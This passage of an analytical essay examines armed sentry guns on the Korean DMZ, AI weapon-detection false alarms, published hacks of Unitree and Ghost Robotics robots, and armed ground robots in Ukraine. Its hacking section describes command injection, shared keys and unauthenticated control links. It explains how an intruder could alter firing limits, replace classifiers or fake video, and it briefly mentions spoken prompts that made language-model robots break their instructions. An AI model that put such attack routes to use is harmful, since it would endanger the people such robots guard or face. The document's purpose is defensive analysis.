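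Reviewers also misjudge some of the flags they see. According to Jacobs, human analysts at the company behind the clarinet alarm check each detection before the company alerts a school. An operator who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may dismiss the next alarm without looking closely.

At Kenwood High School, armed police responded to a weapon alert about a crisp bag even though reviewers had correctly judged it false. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the school system's security staff cancelled the alert after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal nevertheless contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, says that an official inquiry found she had missed the cancellation and had no training on the system.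 According to the students' lawsuit, officers made them kneel on concrete and handcuffed them. According to the lawsuit, the inquiry also found that more than 99 percent of the system's weapon alerts in the county's schools were false.

The principal sent her message 15 minutes after the alert. An armed robot could fire within seconds, so a cancellation that doesn't reach its recipient could be fatal unless an operator must approve each shot.

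## Sentry guns on the Korean border

An army can avoid much of the recognition problem by putting its gun where innocent people should not be. Scharre's submarine example relies on location in the same way. South Korea seemed to have a suitable place on land in the Demilitarised Zone (DMZ), a strip about 250 km long and 4 km wide that has separated it from North Korea since the armistice of 1953. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), Samsung's engineers programmed a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, to identify any person in the zone as an enemy.

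### The SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II

Samsung Techwin finished developing the SGR-A1 in 2006, and another South Korean company, DODAAM, followed with the larger Super aEgis II in 2010. Both are stationary gun turrets that turn to follow a target. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, explains that such guns recognise people mainly by heat and motion and so cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The table combines figures from the SIPRI survey with Velez-Green's.

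| | SGR-A1 | Super aEgis II |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Light machine gun, range about 800 m | 12.7 mm heavy machine gun |
| Detects a person by day | At about 3.2 km | At about 3 km |
| Detects a person by night | At about 1.6 km | At about 2.2 km |
| Other reported abilities | Recognises raised arms | Senses explosives under outer clothing |

These distances assume a clear view, and much of the DMZ is wooded hills. We Are The Mighty's *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ* quotes Samsung's spokesman Huh Kwang-hak, who promoted the robots by saying that human soldiers "can easily fall asleep". But StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reports that South Korea halted plans to replace guards with sensors and armed robots after an early year-long test, because the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops trying to cross.

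Sources disagree about where the SGR-A1 served. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) reports that a defence ministry spokesman confirmed tests along the border, and cites a Korean news agency's report that the army had installed a $330,000 unit at a guard post inside the DMZ. According to SecurityInformed, Samsung Techwin claimed successful deployments along the DMZ and in the Panama Canal Zone. SIPRI says the army never fielded either gun in the DMZ, because the armistice prohibits weapons there, but did try out the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq. The prohibition is weak evidence that the guns were kept out of the DMZ, because both Koreas have built guard posts there since the 1960s.

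SIPRI listed the SGR-A1 as retired by 2017. StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) reports that South Korea installed unmanned towers with sensors and machine guns along the DMZ sixteen years earlier, which matches the date of the SGR-A1 trial. It is unclear whether any of those guns still work. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* reports that South Korea has also tested the Super aEgis II in the DMZ. By 2017 DODAAM had reportedly exported it to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it guarded air bases and other important sites.

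### Who decides to fire

Velez-Green thought the SGR-A1 could probably fire by itself under the watch of an operator who could stop it. He relied partly on a 2007 interview with Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team. Yoo said that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green took "should" to imply that the robot could decide, but an engineer could have said the same thing about a gun that always needed human approval to fire. Velez-Green also cited Arkin, several news outlets and the report by Lin and colleagues, which states that the gun has a fully automatic mode but gives no source.

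Samsung denied that the guns could fire on their own. The company told *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person had to use a key before pressing the fire button, and Huh said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and so had an incentive to call this one autonomous, also wrote that the gun fires if a human grants the command. SIPRI adds that each robot reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

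Velez-Green replied that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode after the bad press about killer robots. This gives them a motive to lie, but doesn't show that they did. The evidence that the army kept a human in charge of the trigger is better than the evidence that the gun could fire without one, though both could be true.

Customers can choose how much human control the Super aEgis II requires. DODAAM designed the gun to detect, question, warn and shoot people without human help, but according to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then offered three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. DODAAM said that all its customers used this mode. But StrategyPage (2020) reports that the company can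 modify most of the safety features at a customer's request, so the need for human approval may not be permanent.

### From detection to the decision to shoot

Suppose a man walks south through the DMZ at night towards an SGR-A1. If the camera picks up his body heat at 1.6 km and he walks at 5 km an hour, the soldiers have almost ten minutes before he comes within range of the gun. If trees hide him until he is 100 metres away, they have just over a minute before he reaches the gun.

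An infiltrator can shorten that time by crawling behind a ridge or waiting for fog. He can also avoid the camera altogether by using a tunnel, and North Korea has dug at least four under the zone. An innocent man may use the same ridge because it is the easiest path. If the camera fails to detect him at long range, he has less time to hear a warning and respond to it.

The SGR-A1 then challenges people, trying to identify them through voice recognition and an access code, according to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*. An operator can also talk to them through the robot's loudspeaker. The code is useful when a South Korean patrol returns in the dark, but it only shows who knows it, and a defector or a lost farmer wouldn't. An infiltrator is more likely to know it, because he may have overheard a patrol or forced it out of a prisoner. The army can change the code every day, but a tired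 soldier may then give the previous day's code.

Anyone can fail the challenge if wind or a stream keeps them from hearing it, and someone who hears a voice shouting in the dark may run. People on both sides of the Korean border speak Korean, so language is less of a problem there than on most borders. It is a bigger problem around an air base in Qatar or the Emirates, where most workers come from abroad and many speak little Arabic or English.

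If the man can't give the code, he can put up his hands. The Human Rights Watch photograph shows a soldier surrendering to the SGR-A1 in a test, but one demonstration doesn't show how often the software recognises the gesture in rain, behind bushes or from someone with an injured arm. Velez-Green describes the surrender motion as dropping a weapon and raising the hands, but an unarmed man has no weapon to drop, and a farmer who raises his hands while still holding a hoe may look as if he is refusing to surrender.

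An infiltrator might pretend to surrender by raising his arms, either to get close enough to throw a grenade or to keep the operator and the nearest patrol busy while others cross elsewhere. Unlike a lone robot, a border post has soldiers who can come out and search him.

DODAAM was also reportedly working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. This would help a patrol that forgot the code, but uniforms are easy to copy. The North Korean commandos who tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968 wore South Korean uniforms.

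The operator and commander must then decide how to respond to a man who has not given a code or clearly surrendered. They can keep talking, send a patrol or fire. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* mentions rubber bullets as a warning, while Army Technology lists a machine gun and a 40 mm grenade launcher. Waiting gives the man time to explain himself if he is lost, but it also gives him time to reach the fence if he is an infiltrator. If a patrol is close enough, it can find out which he is.

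In automatic mode, the software makes this decision with much less information. Velez-Green suggests that a supervisor could switch off a gun that attacked the wrong person, using a remote signal or a switch on the gun. He concedes that this would probably come too late for the first victims, because the supervisor is unlikely to foresee the mistake. People tend to cross the Korean border alone or in small groups, so there may be no one left to save by switching off the gun.

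### The people who enter an empty zone

Velez-Green's argument for automatic fire depends on there being no civilians in the DMZ. He points out that most North Korean refugees avoid it by travelling through China, Laos and Thailand, so the army can reasonably presume that anyone within the gun's range is a combatant. He accepts that the same gun would do more harm than good on the border between the United States and Mexico, where most people who cross illegally are no military threat.

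But the zone does have civilians in it. Fewer than 200 people live in Daeseong-dong, a South Korean village inside the DMZ, and farm the land around it. Other farmers work just south of the zone with permits from the army. In 1997 North Korean soldiers seized two villagers who were gathering acorns near the line that divides the DMZ, and held them for several days. Even if an army keeps its guns away from the village, it can't be sure that no villager will approach them.

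Some people also enter on purpose without meaning harm. On the night of 2 October 2012, a North Korean soldier climbed the fences near the east coast, walked up to a South Korean barracks and knocked on the door. Nobody answered, so he tried another building, where he told the soldiers who came out that he wanted to defect. The military first claimed that a surveillance camera had spotted him, then admitted that nobody had noticed him until he knocked.

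The case is embarrassing for human sentries, because the defector could have killed people in their beds if he had come to attack the barracks. A gun that detected him at the first fence and alerted an operator would have been safer for the soldiers and perhaps for him, since he could have surrendered there. A gun that fired automatically might have killed him unless he understood the challenge and made the right gesture in time. As an enemy soldier who had not yet surrendered, he might have been a lawful target, but South Korea would have lost a man it wanted to receive.

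Other soldiers cross by mistake. In June 2024, groups of North Korean troops carrying pickaxes and other tools strayed over the dividing line while working, and went back when South Korean soldiers fired warning shots. If a sentry gun had killed them, their deaths might have started a wider fight. People also approach from the south. StrategyPage's 2026 article mentions a South Korean criminal who tried to escape arrest by crossing.

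According to a 2020 StrategyPage article, people have entered the prohibited areas around exported Super aEgis II guns a few times, but it is unclear whether the gun has ever shot anyone in automatic mode.

On most days nobody enters the zone, but how often the gun's rule is wrong depends only on the people who do. Suppose that over some years ten people enter one stretch of it: two infiltrators, three defectors and five people who are lost. A rule that treats them all as attackers is wrong about eight of the ten. If better fences and signs then keep out all five of the lost people, the rule is still wrong about three of the remaining five, because defectors, like infiltrators, have strong reasons to get past a fence.

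### Guard dogs, landmines and the law

Lin and colleagues suggested that armed sentry robots could guard the perimeter of a closed zone if everyone knew that the army would presume trespassers to be enemy combatants, and if there were enough barriers or other safeguards to stop a child, for example, from wandering in. Under those conditions, they thought, the danger to civilians seemed the same as when people protect property with guard dogs.

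The conditions are sensible, and they would have kept out most of the lost people in the example. The comparison with dogs is less convincing, because it works for the probability of harm but not for its seriousness, a distinction Lin and colleagues make elsewhere in their report. A handler can call off a dog that is mauling a trespasser, and most people survive a bite, but few would survive a burst from a 12.7 mm machine gun.

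A landmine is a closer comparison, because it also attacks whoever enters. They object to landmines because these can't discriminate, and say that a robot's software gives it at least some ability to do so. An SGR-A1 programmed to treat every person as an enemy loses most of that ability. Unlike a mine, it can still warn people and accept a surrender, provided its loudspeaker and gesture software work. It can also wait for an operator, except in automatic mode.

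The legal objection is that the law presumes an unidentified person to be a civilian, and an army can't reverse that presumption by putting up a fence. A civilian who ignores a sign is trespassing, which alone doesn't amount to taking part in hostilities. Supporters can answer that the presumption applies only in cases of doubt, and that a well-marked zone removes the doubt. SIPRI records a similar split among lawyers. Some consider automatic fire necessarily unlawful because the gun can't tell civilians from soldiers. Others would allow it where an army can reasonably assume that no civilians are present and the force is proportionate, and they give the DMZ as an example.

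Supporters are right that location can be evidence of who someone is. A man cutting through the third fence at night is more likely to be an infiltrator than a man on a village road. But location alone doesn't settle the question in the DMZ, because the village of Daeseong-dong is inside the zone and defectors cross it. Location is enough reason to stop someone and send soldiers to find out who he is, and a gun under human control can help them do that.

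Velez-Green's best argument for automatic fire is that operators couldn't approve each shot quickly enough in a large attack, with many people crossing at once. Seoul is only 35 miles (56 km) from the border, and he argues that a gun that could cope with such an attack would make North Korea less likely to attempt one. An army could reserve the automatic mode for that emergency, but frightened villagers and deserting soldiers would also be trying to cross during a war, so the zone would be less likely to contain only attackers than in peacetime.

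## Robot dogs and humanoids taken over by hackers

Requiring an operator to approve each shot protects people only if the approval comes from the operator. Someone who breaks into the robot or its radio link may be able to send the approval himself. Armies don't invite outsiders to hack their weapons, but anyone can buy a commercial robot and look for flaws in it. Much of the published work concerns Unitree, a Chinese company that sells humanoids and robot dogs. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers choose Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable.

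### Break-ins at Bluetooth range

Unitree's G1 is a humanoid that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg) and costs around $20,000. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported that anyone within Bluetooth range of a G1 could take it over. Owners use Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to connect the robot to their Wi-Fi. The flaw was a command injection, in which a machine runs text it should only have treated as data. It gave the intruder root access, or full control of the robot's computer.

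The robot encrypted its Bluetooth messages, but Unitree had built the same key into every G1 and into other humanoids and robot dogs. Anyone who learned the key from one robot could use it on all of them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a list of flaws kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that the affected models share firmware, the software built into a device.

The audit also found that the G1 sent data about its battery, joints and software to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. The researchers suspected that it might also send sound and video, but could not confirm this. If the G1 were used as a guard robot, whoever ran the servers could tell from the battery data alone when it was about to stop working.

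Makris and Finisterre claimed that an infected robot could find others in Bluetooth range and take them over automatically. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, so the spread was still a prediction. They had contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July, and they made the flaw public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, but it didn't say which ones. Makris was worried because police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected robot dogs.

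Despite all this, the audit called the G1's security the most mature its researchers had seen in a commercial robot, and Mayoral-Vilches's fuller report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), gave it a B+. That grade is hard to trust, because the audit credits the G1 with having no secrets built into its software but also describes built-in keys that give access to the whole fleet. If the G1 is still more secure than most commercial robots, security in those robots must be weak.

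### Laflamme's findings on the Go2 and the G1 EDU

In October 2025 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme and a colleague bought a Go2, one of Unitree's robot dogs, and found two ways to get root access. According to Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026), one worked because the robot accepted internal messages without checking who had sent them, though an intruder had to be able to reach the robot's network. The other required the intruder to tamper with action programs stored in the robot's phone app. In both demonstrations, the intruder's program stayed on the robot and ran when someone pressed a chosen button on the handheld controller, so an owner could have set it off without knowing. The pair worked on a single robot and did not need it to infect another.

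Unitree released a fix for the app flaw in February 2026. It had already blocked the original attack, which used the robot's internal messages, on the ordinary Go2. Laflamme expected that flaw to stay open in the EDU version, sold for education and research, because of its customers' requirements. Those customers program the robot themselves, so they need a way to send it programs. An army that wants to install its own software would need one too, and would have to keep everyone else from using it.

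Keeping flaws secret until a fix is ready doesn't always work either. Laflamme had given the link to his report only to Unitree, but in November 2025 a researcher at a Chinese security lab posted it on X. Laflamme thought this was an honest mistake and got the link taken down.

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU. In August 2026 he published two more routes to root access, one through the robot's network and one that began within Bluetooth range. The network route relied on path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker save a file where it doesn't belong. The Bluetooth route combined several flaws, which VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* classes as missing authentication and writing outside the proper area of memory. Another weakness was in Unitree's cloud service, which would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account,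 without checking that they owned the robot.

Either route gave control of the computer that runs the camera, speaker and motors, and Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). He also made one hacked G1 attack another automatically, but The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that he tried this only with two robots in one room. Such an attack keeps spreading only if each infected robot infects more than one other, on average, before someone cleans it. Robots guarding posts 400 metres apart would mostly be out of Bluetooth range of each other, but they would be much easier to infect while charging side by side in a shed.

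Unitree fixed its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published, which stopped the attack he had demonstrated. An intruder now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that is said to block the Bluetooth attack, though Laflamme had not checked it. Robots without the update still have the flaws in their onboard software.

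### A robot dog that soldiers use

The article in Modern Robotics & A.I., dated 4 December 2026, also describes flaws in a "military-style robot dog", the Vision 60, made by the American company Ghost Robotics. The original advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026), concerns version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app.

Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a password, watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. An intruder with a modified app could join a session unnoticed while the operator was connected. An intruder could also intercept the connection between the operator and the robot, cut the operator off and prevent the operator from regaining control. INCIBE listed no known attacks using these flaws and no fix for them.

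An intruder first had to get onto the local network, which is harder than standing nearby with a phone. But INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an earlier advisory on a different software version, described a worse flaw. Operators could connect to the robot over Wi-Fi or the mobile phone network, but its communications had neither encryption nor authentication, so an outsider could pose as the operator's tablet and take full control. The advisory listed no fix either.

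It also reported that the sockets on the robot's body accepted any device without authentication. The unarmed man who walks up to a robot might therefore only need to plug something in, rather than tip it over or unbolt anything. If the rules forbid the operator to shoot him, he may have time to do this and leave, and the operator might not realise that someone else now has access to the robot.

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60. The US Air Force used one on a simulated mission in April 2023. Focus' *Армия США получит первых боевых роботов-собак* describes its role as reconnaissance but notes that it has been demonstrated with weapons. One appeared with a rifle on its back at an army trade show in Washington in 2021, and the US Army sent one with a gun turret to Saudi Arabia for tests in 2024. Neither advisory mentions a weapon, so they don't show that an intruder could have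 fired one. That would have been possible only if the gun took commands through the same unprotected channel.

Modern Robotics & A.I. also reports that a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database of known weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software on 2 December 2026. Of the 1,134 weaknesses the group assessed, attackers could exploit 897 (79 percent) over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. The group could confirm a fix for only 127 of 255 weaknesses in robots themselves.

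These figures cover only flaws that somebody looked for and published, so they don't measure how many of the world's robots are vulnerable to attack. Companies may also have fixed some of the other 128 flaws without announcing it. But an army that buys a robot can't assume that a publicly known flaw has a fix.

### What an intruder can do to the rules

Suppose the robot beside the farm track has orders to hold fire on anyone more than twenty metres away. A hacker with root access could change the limit to two hundred metres, and the robot would then treat people working in the next field as too close. If the hacker changed it to zero, accomplices could walk up and take the gun without being fired on.

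Smaller changes would be harder to notice. An intruder could raise the weapon detector's threshold so that it missed more armed people, or lower it so that it flagged more unarmed ones. Either change would mean altering one number, perhaps only for the hour in which his side planned to pass. Soldiers who investigated afterwards might blame the misses on poor light.

Arkin's ethical governor has some protection against hackers because changing its record of the law of war requires two-key permission. But an intruder who controls the whole computer may be able to bypass the governor without changing that record.

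An intruder can also falsify what the robot sees. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme, who listed replacing the G1's AI models and tampering with its perception among the things an intruder could do. On an armed robot, a replacement classifier might work normally in every test but ignore anyone wearing a particular armband. Unlike the marines at the roundabout, fighters wouldn't have to hide or guess what confused the detector, because their own side would have chosen the armband.

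Human approval is a weak defence against faked video. An intruder can hide men walking along a track by replacing the live video with footage of the track empty, so the operator sees no reason to fire. If the intruder edits a rifle into a farmer's hands, even a careful operator may approve the shot.

Opponents can sometimes manipulate a robot's perception without breaking in. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reports a 2026 demonstration by VicOne, which sells robot security. VicOne had trained a robot dog to make a heart sign when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and take a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer. When researchers put a printed flyer in front of the woman, the dog took the fighting pose. The company chose both the training and the flyer, so this is weak evidence about robots in use. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers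 also used spoken words to make robots controlled by language models violate their instructions.

A more direct attack is to fake an order. A robot that fires only with human approval is safe only if it can verify who gave the approval. The Vision 60 software described in the 2025 advisory could not distinguish a stranger's commands from the operator's. An armed robot with that flaw might shoot a civilian on a stranger's order, and its records would list the shot as properly approved. An intruder with root access might also delete the recordings that Canning hoped would prove who was to blame, or change them to incriminate the operator.

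An intruder who only wants to get past the robot can trigger its emergency stop or turn its camera to the wall, without taking control of the gun. If the robot is a supervised autonomous weapon, cutting its link to the operator may do more harm, because the robot could keep choosing targets after the only person who could veto an attack has lost contact.

### Signed software and authenticated commands

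A digital signature lets a robot check where its software came from. The maker computes the signature with a secret key, and the robot checks it with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. If someone changes even one instruction, the check fails and the robot should refuse to run the software.

Encrypting a software update doesn't protect it from someone who has the encryption key, because they can alter the update and encrypt it again. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes this problem in Unitree's robots, which might trust an altered update because an attacker could obtain the key material. All the Unitree models on sale in late February 2026 appeared to be affected, though INCIBE knew of no published way to subvert the update process and install an altered version.

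A valid signature shows who made the software but not whether it has flaws. Laflamme broke into the G1 EDU through mistakes in Unitree's own programs, which signing would not have removed. An intruder can also leave the stored software untouched and change only what is in memory while it runs, which a check at start-up won't detect.

Old software versions are another problem because they have known flaws but still carry genuine signatures, so a hacker could reinstall one. The robot can be set to block older versions, but then soldiers can't undo an update that disables the gun during an operation.

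The army also has to protect the robot's settings, such as the twenty-metre line. Commanders change them from one mission to the next, so someone near the front needs a key that can approve changes. An enemy is less likely to steal the key if only a distant headquarters holds it, but then a commander who learns that refugees are coming down the track can't tighten the rule until headquarters answers.

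Authentication lets the robot check that a command is genuine, as a signature does for software. The operator's control unit adds a code to each command, computed from the command and a secret key, and the robot rejects any command without the right code. Each message also carries a running number, so the robot rejects a genuine order to fire that an intruder has recorded and sent again. Authentication would have stopped the impersonation described in the 2025 advisory on the Vision 60. It would not stop someone who had captured the control unit or bribed its operator, and it cannot show whether an authenticated picture is true. An enemy can still jam the link without knowing any key.

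Giving each robot its own key limits the damage from a stolen key. Suppose an army has 20 robots and an enemy has a 5 percent chance of obtaining any particular key. If all the robots share one key, the enemy has a 5 percent chance of controlling all 20. If each robot has its own key and the chances are independent, the enemy still gets one robot on average (20 × 0.05 = 1), but the chance that it gets more than three is only about 1.6 percent.

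However, separate keys raise the chance that a thief takes over at least one robot from 5 to about 64 percent. An army that mainly fears losing a whole line of guard posts at once should still prefer them. They help much less if one server stores all the keys, since a thief can then steal them all, or if that server gives them to strangers, as Unitree's did.

An armed robot needs a separate rule for who can use its emergency stop. If anyone can use it, an intruder can switch off a robot guarding a post. But restricting it to the operator would prevent soldiers standing next to the robot from stopping it when it is shooting the wrong people. A physical button is a reasonable compromise where friendly soldiers are always nearby. On a robot working alone, any unarmed person who reached the button could disable the robot.

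### Separate circuits and physical interlocks

On the G1, one computer runs the camera, speaker and motors, so an intruder who controls it controls nearly everything. Engineers can give an armed robot's trigger its own small computer, with its own link and key and no connection to the robot's other computers. An intruder who got in through the Wi-Fi might then drive the robot away, but he couldn't order it to fire. The trigger's computer would also need far less software than a whole robot, so engineers could check that software more thoroughly.

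Separation works best when a human approves each shot. The operator also needs a separate camera for the gun, because an intruder who controls the main camera can trick him into firing. An autonomous weapon can't have the same separation because its classifier has to send the firing signal to the trigger, so an intruder who changes the classifier can make the gun fire. Separation also doesn't stop an intruder from using the motors. If the gun is fixed to the body, an intruder who steers the robot also aims the gun, and may turn it towards the operator's own soldiers just as the operator pulls the trigger.

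A physical interlock is a part that keeps the gun from firing until a person moves that part, such as a pin in the firing mechanism or a switch that breaks the trigger's electric circuit. A hacker can't remove a steel pin remotely, so they can't fire the gun while the robot is travelling or standing in a depot with the pin in place. This would be especially useful against an attack that spreads between parked robots, because none of them could shoot even if all were infected.

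The pin protects only until a soldier pulls it and leaves. A robot on guard all night has to be ready to fire all night, and an intruder can wait until the pin is out. A motor could put the pin back by remote control, but the interlock would then depend on software and a radio link, with the weaknesses it was meant to avoid. Anyone who captures the robot can also remove the pin by hand.

Mechanical stops that limit where the gun can turn keep working while the gun is armed. On a fixed post, a limit as narrow as the one on SWORDS would keep a hacker from aiming the gun at the base, but not from shooting farmers in front of it. On a moving robot, the stops offer little protection, because a hacker who controls the tracks can turn the whole robot.

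### From consumer robots to military ones

The researchers got into Unitree's robots largely through features meant for convenience, such as Bluetooth setup, a phone app and a cloud service. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to keep the robots on isolated Wi-Fi and switch Bluetooth off. An army can go further by buying robots without these features, using military radios and issuing the keys itself. The particular attacks on the G1 and Go2 therefore probably wouldn't work on a robot built for combat.

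The underlying mistakes found in toys and research machines also appear in the Vision 60, a robot made for soldiers. Its software lacked basic authentication in two sets of findings nine months apart. Military customers may run it with different radios or software from the versions INCIBE describes. The advisories don't cover those setups, so they don't show whether the army's robots have the flaws.

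Secrecy makes the security of other military robots harder to judge. If few flaws in a robot have been published, it may be secure, or the army may not have let outsiders examine it. An enemy who captures one can examine it, and will have more time and a stronger motive than researchers who buy their own robots.

A hacker may also need less skill than before. IOActive (2026), a security company that had studied robots nine years earlier, wrote that AI had removed the need for specialised knowledge. In a study the company contributed to, an AI hacking program received only each robot's name and access to it, without manuals or earlier research. The study covered consumer robots, so it is unclear how much such a program would help against a military robot whose makers had fixed the simple mistakes.

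The Unitree and Vision 60 findings also don't show whether an intruder could take over an armed robot in use. He would have to get within radio range of people who might shoot him, and his access might last only until someone noticed. He would also have to get past whatever separates the robot's main computer from its gun, which the G1 and Go2 findings couldn't test because those robots have no guns.

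Focus reports that the US Army is to receive 14 CODiAQ robot dogs, which can carry a grenade launcher or a shotgun, and that special forces are due to begin trials in October 2026. A Pentagon review found that the robot could aim, control its fire with the help of AI and shut down when necessary. Such a review can confirm that the shutdown works without showing whether an enemy could trigger or prevent it.

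## Armed robots in Ukraine: surrender and remote control

Armed ground robots regularly fire at people in Ukraine, whereas SWORDS seems never to have fired in combat and the record of the Korean sentry guns is unclear. Most information about the robots in Ukraine comes from Ukrainian units and manufacturers, who have reasons to advertise their successes. According to Deccan Herald's *Killer robots*, Ukraine wants to show its Western partners that an outnumbered army can keep fighting, and President Volodymyr Zelensky hopes to sell such machines abroad or trade them for other weapons. Russian channels have the opposite bias and publish videos of robots that Russian drones have destroyed.

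### Missions, weapons and operators

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most delivered supplies or evacuated wounded soldiers. The same article reports only dozens of assaults by robots with gun turrets. In TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*, a source in NC13, a company of the 3rd Assault Brigade that specialises in ground robots, claimed more than 100 attacks by April, but that figure includes robots that blow themselves up. Deccan Herald reported more than 9,000 missions by armed robots in March, but it probably mistook the ministry's total of 9,072 missions of every kind that month for the number of armed missions.

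Some armed robots drive up to a dugout and explode. Others carry a gun or grenade launcher and are meant to return. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes two of the best-known gun robots, the Droid TW-7.62 and the larger TW 12.7, each named after its machine gun's calibre in millimetres. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* puts the TW 12.7's price at $26,000 to $29,000, about an eighth of what SWORDS cost, and its ammunition load at 300 rounds.

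People still do most of the driving and shooting. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says operators control most of the robots remotely, and software mainly helps with particular tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. In The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, Reuters journalists who visited NC13 describe operators sitting in front of screens with controllers in their hands, firing a robot's machine gun into a line of trees and talking to each other over Discord, a chat service popular with gamers.

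DevDroid says that the TW 12.7 can set its own course, but Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* says it is unclear how much the robot can navigate or fight by itself. The smaller TW-7.62 uses AI to identify targets, according to Tangermann's *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* (2026). But TechRadar's *'Not 300 but almost'* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces don't want to automate the choice of targets, because the software could malfunction where the robots encounter civilians and soldiers.

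In early November 2026, Russian channels published footage of the largest reported attack so far, in which they said 28 Ukrainian robots approached Russian lines near Lyman. According to a Russian channel's list, repeated in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), eighteen robots carried two single-shot grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. The channel claimed that Russian troops spotted the robots on the way and stopped them with explosive drones.

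Ukraine had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, but *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) treats it as the largest confirmed assault of its kind. The footage suggests that a large attack took place, though Axe says it doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to attack.

### Forty-five days at a crossroads

The best-known Ukrainian claim is that a single TW 12.7 robot held a position for 45 days. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military's news service, says the robot's machine gun suppressed every attempt to break through. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps calls the position a "key intersection under constant adversary attack" and says the operator was about 10 km away.

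NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Business Insider that no soldiers were at the position, but the robot did not stay there for 45 days. It went to several positions when local command posts requested it. Every two days it drove to a crew sheltering about 4 km behind the front. The crew needed four hours to service and reload the gun and recharge the battery, or two hours after the unit bought spare batteries. The four-hour stops took up about 8 percent of the robot's time, not counting the drive. A Russian observer who learned this timetable could have told his side when to cross, unless other weapons covered the position while the robot was away.

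The robot also had a lot of help from drones and other troops. Aerial drones detected Russian movements and passed targeting data to the operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, told the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal in September 2026 that the machine gun made advancing soldiers lie down, and other troops then attacked them with a grenade launcher or explosive drones.

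All these accounts go back to the unit, its corps or the manufacturer, and they give different dates. Poritskyi places the mission in the summer of 2024, the corps in the summer of 2025 and Business Insider in December 2025. The corps released a video of the robot firing, but the target is outside the picture.

A heavy machine gun with drones overhead could plausibly have stopped infantry attacks. But none of the accounts mentions whether anyone came to the crossroads unarmed. If only armed attackers came, the operator hardly had to tell fighters from civilians, so we can infer little from the 45 days about how he would have dealt with the man on the farm track.

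### How a soldier surrenders to a robot

Several Russian soldiers have surrendered to these robots, though the known cases are few. In the summer of 2025, NC13 attacked a position in the Kharkiv region that infantry had twice failed to take. According to the brigade's account in TAG24, the unit sent four robots, each carrying more than 60 pounds (27 kg) of explosives. One blew up the entrance to a bunker, and another drove up and stopped there. The surviving Russians then wrote on cardboard that they were surrendering. Hubina (2025), in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, adds that aerial drones escorted the prisoners to Ukrainian lines.

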